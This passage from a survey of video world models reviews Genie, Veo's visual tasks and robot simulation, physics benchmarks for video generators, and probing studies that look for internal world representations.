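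As with the language model in Solaris, this makes it hard to tell what the world model itself has learned. The original Genie's results are easier to interpret because it received only a picture and one of eight codes, but its worlds were far simpler.

DeepMind published a detailed account of the first Genie, including the amount of training video, the size of each network and the training method, but withheld the trained model, the dataset and examples from it. Yu and colleagues list the games used to train Genie 2 as unknown. In *SolarWM*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked the official releases of many world models in August 2026 and found no public weights, code or training data for Genie 3.

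The Indian Express describes Genie 4's training data only as closely reflecting the physical aspects of the world, which could mean films, games, simulations or all three. As with Solaris, outsiders cannot tell which of its scenes are new to the model. The claim that Genie 4 simulates aerodynamics and collisions accurately also comes from DeepMind itself. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* mentions that the model still has problems with drifting details, sound and written text.

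### A driving simulator built on Genie 3

The Free Press Journal also reports, citing Wikipedia, that the self-driving company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised model for driving simulation. This could be valuable because the model might generate dangerous events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

An event missing from Waymo's recordings can still appear in the data used to train the simulator's backbone, Genie 3. Waymo's cars may never have filmed a flooded motorway, for example, but Genie 3's undisclosed training data may include many videos of floods. The simulator would then combine knowledge from two sources, much as GameFactory combines Minecraft controls with scenes from its backbone.

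A simulator for testing cars has to generate new situations and make them realistic. If it showed cars keeping their grip in deep water, engineers could be convinced by the video and draw dangerous conclusions. The newspaper's brief account includes no test of realism.

Engineers could test how a simulator handles events missing from its training data by withholding all recordings of a rare event, such as a vehicle skidding on ice, and training the simulator on the rest. They would then give it the opening seconds of the withheld recordings and compare the generated speeds and paths with the real ones. This method cannot directly check an event that nobody has recorded, but good results on several kinds of withheld event would be indirect evidence that the simulator can also handle unrecorded events.

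### An hour of video after five-second training clips

A generated video can be new in its length even when its scene is familiar. Huang and colleagues trained four models, with 5 to 33 billion parameters, on five-second sequences and report rollouts lasting from minutes to an hour. An hour is 720 times the training length, or 57,600 frames at the models' 16 frames per second.

The researchers adapted existing video backbones in three stages. They first trained each model to generate whole clips that follow a given camera movement, then to generate a clip in blocks, each based on the real earlier blocks. In the last stage, which addresses exposure bias, they had the model continue from its own output and trained it to produce results more like those of the first-stage model.

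For the published long rollouts, Huang and colleagues used the smallest model. Each run started from one picture and followed a preset camera path, with the same written description throughout. The researchers did not restart the model, insert reference images or join separate clips. Some of the minute-long runs started from pictures made by image generators, some in styles that are rare in the training data. The hour-long runs started from real frames withheld from the training set, so these runs test an unfamiliar duration with a familiar kind of scene.

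The evidence consists of frames sampled from each run. Huang and colleagues describe the final frames as recognisable and coherent, but they publish no measurement of how the picture, the camera path or the contents of the scene change over the hour. The camera path was also preset, so nobody was reacting to what the model generated.

The results suggest that errors in picture quality do not simply pile up. If they grew with the square of the number of chunks, as *Clean Forcing* describes, 720 five-second chunks would accumulate more than 500,000 times the error of one. The last training stage has probably taught the model to correct flaws in its own frames. But the model can sharpen a blurred door and still get its original details wrong.

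The written description may also help the final frames resemble the first. In training, these descriptions covered the lasting features of a scene, such as its buildings, plants and light, in 60 to 150 words. The model receives the same description throughout a rollout, so it could lose all information about the original street and still generate a street that matches the text.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Wonder*, identify three things that go wrong in long rollouts of earlier models:

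- **Camera control:** The training that makes a model fast often has no direct penalty for departing from the requested path. If each requested 90-degree turn came out as 85 degrees, four turns would leave the view 20 degrees away from where it began.
- **Memory:** A model that stores only recent frames or a compressed summary loses details of places the user has left. A model that consults every earlier frame becomes slower as the session continues.
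- **Picture quality:** Flaws in generated frames affect the frames that follow.

Wonder stores its full history but selects a fixed amount of relevant material for each new step, so the delay does not grow as the session gets longer. Xu and colleagues report that in rollouts of about a minute, it keeps places consistent when the camera returns to them.

Returning the camera to its starting point would test SolarWM better than checking whether the final frame is sharp. Researchers could move the camera away from a distinctive building, return after one, ten and 60 minutes, and compare the building with the original. They could repeat the test without the written description to find out how much the text contributes. They could also estimate the camera's path from the generated frames, as Yu and colleagues did, and compare it with the requested path. Outsiders could run these tests, since the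 Hugging Face page for *SolarWM* links to model weights and training data.

Even a perfect score would mainly reflect how well the model handles scenery. More than a third of the dataset's 1.43 million clips are versions from which another model had removed people and vehicles. In a scene where little changes, the model has to move the view and continue the surroundings, which is much the same task in the last minute as in the first five seconds. A candle that burns down over an hour would be a harder test of duration, because a five-second clip shows almost none of the change.

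## Veo: unfamiliar visual tasks and altered robot scenes

Two studies of Google's video generator Veo use tasks whose results researchers can check, unlike the places Genie invents, which have no real counterpart for comparison. In one study, researchers give Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to solve a maze or complete a pattern. In the other, researchers use Veo to simulate a robot in scenes with new objects and repeat the trials with a real robot.

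Veo 3 solved many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, though often in only some of its attempts. The robot simulator correctly predicted which scene changes would cause the most trouble, but it underestimated how often the robot would succeed. Neither study measured whether generated objects move according to physical laws. In benchmarks of other recent generators that do measure this, smooth, coherent clips often violate those laws.

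### Visual tasks as short films

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. In each test, they gave the model a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, and it generated an eight-second clip. They did not train the models further.

The researchers described each task as a change that a video could show. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges become black outlines and everything else fades away. They tried 62 tasks this way, made 12 videos of each with Veo 3, and judged the results themselves.

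| Task | Successful videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Open a jar with two robot hands | 12 |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 11 |
| Fill in a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 6 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
| Colour a black-and-white photograph | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate close to 100% as a sign that it is reliable. The result can depend heavily on what counts as success. When they asked for a video of a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, 11 of the 12 videos showed the person getting it out with a tool, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one.

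On seven further tasks with stricter scoring, Veo 3 clearly improved on Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. In 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Veo 3's best of ten attempts at outlining edges scored 0.77, while the best specialised program scores 0.90.

### One maze and ten attempts

A single maze trial works like this:

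1. A program generates a random maze with white paths, black walls, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal.
2. The prompt asks for the red circle to slide along the white path and stop on the green one, without touching the black areas or moving the camera.
3. Veo generates 192 frames.
4. A second program follows the red circle from frame to frame. It rejects the clip if the circle jumps over a wall, clips a corner or reaches a goal that has moved.
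5. The researchers repeat this ten times with the same maze and prompt, and count the maze as solved if at least one clip passes.

The last step makes success much more likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

The mouse reached the cheese in 2 of 12 videos, a success rate of about 17%. At that rate, ten attempts would include at least one success 84% of the time, even though five out of six videos are wrong.

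The 78% score for the 5 × 5 mazes could therefore reflect very different levels of reliability. A single attempt would succeed only 14% of the time if all the mazes were equally hard, but 78% of the time if Veo always solved some mazes and never solved the others.

Random guessing can also score well when a model gets ten attempts. In another task, Veo had to take the animals out of a photograph and line them up, and a program checked whether the number of animals was still right. The photographs contained one to nine animals, so a single guess would be right one time in nine, but ten guesses would include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 3 scored up to 93%, and Veo 2 did no better than guessing.

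Wiedemer and colleagues argue that because results improve from one attempt to ten, a user can find a good solution in a reasonable number of tries. This is true for mazes, because a program can recognise a valid path. Making several attempts is much less useful for predicting an unfamiliar event, since a user who could pick out the correct clip would hardly need the prediction.

More attempts do not help if the model keeps making the same mistake. In a test of visual analogies, Veo had to apply the change between two pictures to a third. Veo 3 could handle changes of colour and size, but it scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations. Its scores on these two changes fell further when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. Veo 3 tended to flip or turn the object in the wrong direction, while Veo 2 usually copied it unchanged.

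### Who solves the maze?

A language model may rewrite a prompt before it reaches Veo. This rewriting could explain many of Veo's successes, since rewriting prompts alone greatly improved the arithmetic of Zhuge and colleagues' terminal model. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved the Sudoku. They treat the rewriter and the video generator as one system.

As a control, the researchers gave the pictures to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone. When they typed out the mazes as text characters, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9 × 9 mazes. A prompt rewriter of similar ability is therefore unlikely to have supplied the paths through the large mazes.

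The control is indirect, because the rewriter may not be the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a rewriter that solves the mazes only occasionally could also account for some of the successes over ten attempts. Running the same mazes without a rewriter would show whether Veo can solve them on its own. Still, the result is consistent with Tong and colleagues' results for Sora 2, in which the video model also seemed to solve some visual puzzles itself.

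### Random patterns and familiar tricks

Wiedemer and colleagues say Veo 3 "was neither trained nor adapted for" these tasks. This means that nobody set out to teach it the tasks, but they could still appear in its training data. Google has not published that data, and online videos include plenty of animated mazes and drawing tutorials. The researchers suspect that familiar footage affected one result. Veo separated objects from their surroundings better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because green screens are common in video production.

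Google removed near-duplicates from Veo's training data to reduce memorisation, but this would not remove different videos of the same kind of task.

The symmetry test gives the best evidence against simple copying. Veo is given a 10 × 16 grid with a pattern on the left half and has to draw the mirror image on the right. Some patterns were letters and simple objects, and others were randomly coloured cells. With the main prompt, Veo produced a fully correct frame in a single attempt for 65% of the random patterns and 42% of the letters and objects. The random patterns almost certainly appear in no training video, and Veo is very unlikely to have guessed all 80 cells correctly. It must have applied mirroring to new material, although it may have learned mirroring from the many videos that contain mirror effects.

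Veo's success also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the random patterns, it scored 68% when asked to "instantly reflect this pattern" along the central axis, but 8% when told that it was a master symmetry solver who should mirror the left side, although both prompts describe the same result. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound, since a better prompt might always exist. But a user with a new task cannot know in advance which wording will work, which makes the ability less dependable in practice.

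Veo 3 failed altogether at other requests, such as tying two ropes together, making balls move in the direction of arrows drawn on the picture, and sliding a sofa through a doorway without collisions. In one clip, a falling glass landed without breaking and then stood upright on its own.

### From video generator to robot simulator

Generating unfamiliar scenes is useful in robot simulation because developers need to find out what a robot will do with objects it has never handled. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models* that real trials are expensive, and that conventional simulators require a carefully built model of every object and simulate soft materials such as cloth poorly.

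Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a world simulator from Veo 2. They fine-tuned the model on a large collection of robot recordings to generate the frames that should follow from a picture of the scene and a sequence of future robot poses. The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views together as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

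A second network, called a policy, controls the robot. It converts camera pictures and an instruction into movements. To test a policy with an unfamiliar object, the researchers did the following:

1. They took a real picture from the overhead camera and used an image editor, Google's Nano Banana, to add the object, such as a pink kitchen brush. They also changed the instruction, so that the robot had to put the brush in a bowl instead of a banana.
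2. Another fine-tuned version of Veo 2 generated the three missing camera views.
3. The policy received the four pictures and planned a second of movement.
4. The simulator generated the result, which the policy used to plan its next movement.
5. After eight seconds of video, a person judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The new object's appearance therefore comes from the image editor. Veo has to preserve that appearance, show the object from other angles and make it respond when the robot touches it. The movements come from the robot recordings and from the general knowledge of objects that Veo gained in pretraining.

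### Simulated and real success

The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the same policies on real robots. They carried out more than 1,600 real trials, including tests in familiar scenes. Such comparisons between outcomes in generated, unfamiliar scenes and real outcomes are rare.

They first compared eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, and the simulator ranked the versions accurately. They then tested five versions with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and a new object to pick up.

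For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would cause the least trouble, the background more, and the new object the most. The real trials gave broadly the same picture. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. To measure errors in the ranking, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation:

`MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)`

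Here n is the number of conditions. V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of conditions i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real rates for three conditions are 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator predicts 60%, 30% and 40%. The last two are in the wrong order and their real rates differ by 0.10, so the score is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.07. The score for the best policy was 0.06, so any conditions ranked in the wrong order had similar real success rates.

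The correlation could be a coincidence. If it is based on only four pairs of success rates, one for each kind of change, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. The correct order of difficulty and the comparisons between policies make a coincidence less likely. Those comparisons worked best for backgrounds and soft toys. With new objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

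Neither measure penalises a simulator for consistently underestimating success rates. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones in both familiar and altered scenes. Developers could use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but not to determine whether a robot will succeed 95% of the time.

Veo can also correctly predict a failure without simulating much physics. When the best policy was told to pick up an unfamiliar object, many of its failures came from moving towards a familiar one instead. For example, when told to put the brush in the bowl, it reached for the banana. To predict this, Veo only has to show both objects clearly and move the arm as commanded, without simulating how the brush would turn in the gripper.

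The simulator is weakest at modelling contact. Choromanski and colleagues report problems especially with small objects, and in one clip a new object appeared while the gripper was touching another. Mei and colleagues describe objects that appear, vanish or deform as a common fault of video models in robotics. The trials also lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for most household jobs.

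The researchers also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand with the gripper. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. The policy made both mistakes again when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. These are selected examples, so they show that the simulator can find real hazards but not how many it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

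None of the new objects or toys appeared in the policies' training data, but Veo's pretraining data probably includes many teacups, toy elephants and kitchen brushes. The study therefore mainly tests whether Veo can combine ordinary objects with a particular robot.

### Measuring physics in ordinary generators

Veo's robot simulator had extra training on the kind of scene it generates, as did the models of balls and swinging lamps. Most users of video generators rely on a general model without such training. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models, though not Veo, on 40 simple experiments. The models all received the same starting pictures and prompts, and each made four videos of every experiment, for a total of 1,280 across the eight models.

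The benchmark measures relationships that hold at any scale, so it doesn't need a correct reference video. A ball dropped from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in three consecutive equal time intervals, whatever the strength of gravity or the size of the picture. A program tracks the ball and checks the ratio. Other experiments compare the angles of a light ray before and after it hits a mirror, or the periods of two pendulums.

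A language model first gives each video a consistency score C out of 100, based on whether the objects persist and the required event is visible. The physical measurements give a second score, P. The total is

`S = 0.15 C + 0.85 P`

but P counts only if C is at least 80. The table gives the average total over all 40 experiments and three individual results.

| Model | All experiments | Free fall | Light reflection | Connected vessels |
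|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 29.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.9 | 25.8 | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 97.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 24.7 | 95.4 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 |

Free fall is the clearest case of clips that look right but score poorly when their physics is measured. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the average total score was only 26.6. Since passing contributes 12 to 15 points, the average physics score must have been between 14 and 17 out of 100.

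The scores for different experiments are hard to compare, because some of the scoring is much stricter. Most measurements turn an error e into a score between 0 and 1 with

`q = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)`

where a is the error that earns half marks. For free fall, a is 0.10, so distances that are typically 10% off the correct ratio score only 0.5. In the experiment with connected vessels, where water should settle at the same height in both arms of a tube, the error is the difference in height as a share of the frame and a is 1. A visible difference of a tenth of the frame would still score 0.91. The models' high marks for connected vessels may therefore say as much about the scoring as about their grasp of water.

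A low score can also mean that the required event never happened. All eight models got a physics score of zero for a floating block of ice that melts and releases a stone. The water level should fall, because the floating ice displaces enough water to support the stone's weight, while the sunken stone displaces only its own volume. But the benchmark also gives a zero if the program cannot measure a change in level, so the zeros do not mean that every model made the water rise.

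Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 animations with correct physics, which scored 97.5 on average. When ranking two generated videos, the measurements agreed with a human 51.6% of the time. Two humans agreed with each other 56.6% of the time, and a language model that judged the physics directly agreed with a human 43.4% of the time. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on the same experiment than for ranking two similar clips.

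### Gravity chosen by the random seed

A generated video of a falling object can be internally consistent and still have the wrong gravity. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted three open generators for scenes with specific physical values, such as the strength of gravity or a ball's bounciness, and calculated the values from the generated motion. The same procedure recovered the correct values almost exactly from simulated videos.

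In CogVideoX's clips of a thrown disk, gravity depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, and hardly at all on the value requested in the prompt. With one seed, gravity was about 11.4 m/s² for requested values from 5 to 15. With another, it was about 7.1. The average of the two is 9.25 m/s², close to Earth's 9.8, but neither set of clips shows that value.

The difference is hard to notice. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres would land after 0.47 seconds with the first seed and 0.59 with the second, a difference of three frames at 24 frames per second. Both falls are smooth, so a viewer who doesn't measure the distance and time has little reason to think either is wrong.

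Similarly, bouncing balls generated by CogVideoX and another model, DynamiCrafter, lost almost no speed, however bouncy the prompt described them as being. The third model, LTX-Video, mostly left the falling disk near its starting position, even when the prompt described gravity as strong as Jupiter's.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that the seed clearly determined the result in five of the eight combinations of model and experiment with enough data. They considered two explanations for failures at unfamiliar values. A model might always fall back on one default, such as the Earth's gravity, or it might use the closest familiar value, as Kang and colleagues' models did with speeds. Neither explanation fitted the results, because both predict the same value for the same request, whatever the seed.

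A language model also rated how plausible the clips looked, but its ratings had almost no relation to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave full marks to a clip that dissolved into noise and the lowest mark to a cleanly tracked fall. The test used one small model and one prompt, so human raters might do better, but even a careful human could not infer the requested gravity from how natural a clip looks.

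The study covers older models and very plain scenes, and these scenes may be unlike anything in the models' training data. In ten of the 18 combinations, no clip contained measurable motion. Only LTX-Video's falling disk gave firm statistical evidence of no response to the request, and the other estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small response. The pattern still agrees with *PhysResponse*, in which ten generators showed almost no relation between requested and generated gravity.

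Newer versions have improved from a low level. *PhyEvolve* (2026) reports results on PhyWorldBench, a set of 1,050 prompts. To pass, a clip must follow the prompt and meet physical criteria. LTX-Video scored 6.2 out of 100 and the later LTX-Video-2.5 scored 16.5. The newer model scored only 1.0 on prompts that deliberately ask for impossible physics. A generator with adjustable rules could change them to follow these prompts, but LTX-Video-2.5 rarely did.

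## Looking inside: tests for an internal world model

The results for Veo and the other general video generators all come from their clips, which are weak evidence about the networks that produced them. A lookup table could produce a correct clip, and a network whose activations correctly encode an object's speed could still produce a wrong one.

Correct output is therefore the weakest evidence for an internal world model. The evidence is more convincing if changing the input changes the output as the rules of the world require, as in Li and colleagues' edited earthquakes. Many generators fail such tests. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes a generated barrel that rocks in almost the same way after researchers change its mass, although the new mass should alter its path and the side it settles on.

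Researchers have stronger evidence of an internal world model if they can read a quantity, such as speed, from the network's activations. They have the strongest evidence if they can change that quantity inside the network and get the output expected for the new value.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train after the network itself has finished learning. To find out whether a video model's activations contain the speed of a ball, they could do the following:

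1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on clips in which they know the ball's speed.
2. Record the activations of one layer for each clip as a list of numbers, h.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the speed q from h.
4. Test the prediction on clips left out of step 3.

A common version, ridge regression, chooses w and b to minimise

`Σ_i (q_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²`

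where w·h_i multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The last term discourages large weights, because a probe with thousands of activations and only a few hundred clips can easily fit noise. The usual score is

`R² = 1 − Σ_i (q_i − q̂_i)² / Σ_i (q_i − q̄)²`

where q̂_i is the probe's prediction and q̄ the average speed. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A worse probe has a negative score.

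Researchers also train probes on an untrained network, on shuffled labels and on the network's input. If a probe works as well on the input as on the network's activations, the network may only be passing the information along.

Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose every fast shape in the toy arena is red, and a network has two activations. One equals the shape's speed, s, and the other, c, is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The later layers calculate the next speed as 1 + 2c. A probe can read the speed perfectly from the first activation, but if a researcher raises s from 1 to 3 for a blue shape, the output stays at 1. Changing c from 0 to 1 instead raises the output to 3. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the probe is the researcher's tool, not part of the network.

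### A board inside a language model

The method became well known through a language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3". The model received no rules and no picture of the board, so it had to learn even the positions of the squares, such as C4 being below B4, from the lists.

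After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained a new model on data that excluded every game with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences that were absent from its training data.

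The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

Finally, they edited the internal board by changing the activations step by step until the probe read one square, such as E6, as black instead of white. They repeated the edit in the later layers, because those layers also receive information about the original board. They left the list of moves unchanged, so a network that didn't use its internal board would have predicted the same next moves as before. Instead, the predictions shifted towards moves legal on the edited board.

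*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which examined the same model, explains why linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. If we write +1 for the mover's own disc and for a black player, and −1 for the alternatives, then

`colour = owner × player`

No linear function can calculate this product, but a linear probe works well with the right labels. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the quantity in the wrong form.

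In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

### Moving an object by editing a picture's layout

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied the same approach to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures without depth information. They generated 1,000 images and kept the 617 that were suitable. Other networks estimated the distance of every pixel and separated the main object from the background. These estimates served as labels because a generated scene has no true depth.

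The probes received activations from the generator's attention layers at each of 15 denoising steps. To compare the object that a probe outlined with the labelled one, the researchers used the Dice coefficient:

`Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)`

A and B are the two sets of pixels. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't overlap score 0. In the last step the probes averaged 0.85, while probes on a network with random weights scored at most 0.30. The typical depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network.

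The picture's layout appeared in the model's activations long before it was visible. In one example, a probe could outline the main object at step 2, when the picture still looked like noise. In another, a probe could estimate depth in a hotel room at step 5, while an ordinary depth estimator failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11.

To test whether the generator used this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new outline, while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the finished picture moved towards the new position. Its median Dice score with the new outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a baseline without an effective edit.

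The baseline is well above zero because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. For example, if the outline of a square 300 pixels wide were shifted 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, the square would score 0.44 even if it did not move. Similar edits to the depth map reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. The generator therefore uses an internal layout of the scene, although a still picture cannot show whether it also represents how the scene would change over time.

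### Taxi routes without a possible street map

A network may track its position well without a consistent model of the place. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for New York taxi rides (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and probes could usually read the current intersection from the activations.

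The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. It contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others. When the researchers occasionally forced a model to take a detour, it often failed to find a valid route to its destination.

A model can score highly on legal turns despite such errors because many intersections allow the same turns. For example, a model that always predicts "go straight on" would be right wherever the road continues. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection, a consistent model must allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should allow some continuation after one route but not the other.

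For example, driving a block north and then a block east may lead to the same corner as driving east and then north. A model that allows the taxi to continue north after only one of these routes is effectively treating the corner as two different places. This error may never matter on ordinary routes, but it can make the model's directions fail after a detour.

Models trained on random routes formed better maps than models trained on the shortest routes. Recordings of random actions similarly helped NeuralOS and GameFactory.

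### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a trained network assumes when it has to learn something new. They call this its inductive bias. Their test works without probes and needs only a proposed definition of the state:

1. Choose the state that a good world model should track.
2. Invent several small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state.
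3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
4. Check whether each copy gives the same answer for new inputs with the same state, and whether it can give different answers for inputs with different states.

Suppose a counter starts on square 3, the middle of a row of five, and a network has learned to predict sequences of moves to the left (L) and right (R). The sequences RL and LR both return the counter to square 3, and RR takes it to square 5. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the network to answer 1 for RL and 0 for RR, then test it on LR.

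A network that groups sequences by the counter's position will output 1, because LR ends on the same square as RL, while one that groups them by their last letter will output 0, because LR and RR both end in R. If the researchers swap the labels in another task, both outputs should swap. The last-letter network will also treat RL and L alike in every task, although they lead to different squares.

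The orbit experiment applies this idea to planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives its strength as

`F = G m_1 m_2 / r²`

where m_1 and m_2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The fine-tuned network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they did not recover Newton's law, and different sets of solar systems led to different wrong formulas.

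One reply is that a network can predict orbits without representing forces. A planet keeps to an ellipse, so the network can find the ellipse from past positions and continue along it, as Kepler could before Newton. The failure would then have arisen because training allowed this easier solution. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation. It had a transformer predict continuous coordinates, added noise to the input and let the model use only the most recent positions. These changes led the model to represent forces, because a planet's acceleration is easier to work out from a few positions than the shape of its whole orbit is.

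Another objection is that a network might contain a quantity in a form that a few fine-tuning examples don't teach it to use, so failing the test does not prove that the quantity is absent. The test does show that the network did not use Newton's law as its natural starting point for a new task, which matters if people expect it to generalise.

### V-JEPA and the plausibility of a video

Video networks can also pass tests of physical understanding without generating video. V-JEPA learns by predicting a compact numerical description, or representation, of missing parts of a video rather than their pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of possible and impossible events. They compared the representation it predicted with that of the actual video and treated a large error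 as surprise.

In a typical test of this kind, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is either there or gone. V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible videos with high accuracy, without any training on physical laws. This is evidence that predicting video can teach a network about physics, but it does not show that a generator would draw the ball in the right place.

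*The Invisible Hand of Physics* looks for similar information in three generators: Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. The researchers ran each generator backwards, from a finished video to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. Linear probes then classified single videos as possible or impossible. Averaged over two benchmarks, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for Wan and 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos scored 50%, no better than guessing, so the generators must have computed the information themselves.

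Both scores in this comparison come from probes trained with labels, whereas Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA's own prediction errors. The comparison therefore does not mean that Wan predicts events better than V-JEPA.

The researchers also added noise to each of Wan's 30 blocks, its main groups of layers, during generation. Later blocks, around block 22, gave the best readings of plausibility, but noise did the most damage in early blocks, especially blocks 3 to 5. A quantity can therefore be easiest to read in a part of the network that has less influence on the result.

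This intervention is too crude to show how the network uses the information. Noise in an early block may disrupt many things besides physics, and the researchers measured the damage with the same kind of probe. They describe their results as correlational, with only partial causal evidence.

### Speed, gravity and a ball that changes direction

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) made simulated videos of balls that roll, collide or fly through the air. They added noise to the videos and gave them to three pretrained generators, which they had not trained on these videos. While each model tried to remove the noise, they probed its activations to read particular quantities.

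The table gives the R² for three quantities at a moderate noise level. In the first three rows, the probe used only activations from the area around the ball. The last row is for gravity, using activations averaged over the whole picture.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
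| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Gravity, whole picture | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Gravity is the most informative quantity because no single picture shows it. Probes on a single compressed frame scored 0.07 to 0.12, but probes on the activations at the same position in time scored 0.41 to 0.81. The networks must have combined information from several frames and stored the result near the ball.

Kneifl and colleagues gave the network a noisy video in which a ball already moved under the right gravity. Extracting a value from that motion is a different task from turning a number in a prompt into motion, so this result may not conflict with the clips in which CogVideoX ignored the gravity that a prompt requested.

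The researchers also tested the probes in new scenes, such as one with a soda can instead of a ball, or with five balls instead of two. The probes often failed badly without changes because their readings had the wrong scale. After the researchers corrected the scale with ten videos of the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Good readings in one scene therefore don't guarantee that a probe is measuring a general representation of speed.

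The researchers then tried to change the motion. They chose 52 random seeds for which each generator made a ball roll left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with rolling right.

| Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after the push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right after a changed prompt | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
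| Ball rolls right after the opposite push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
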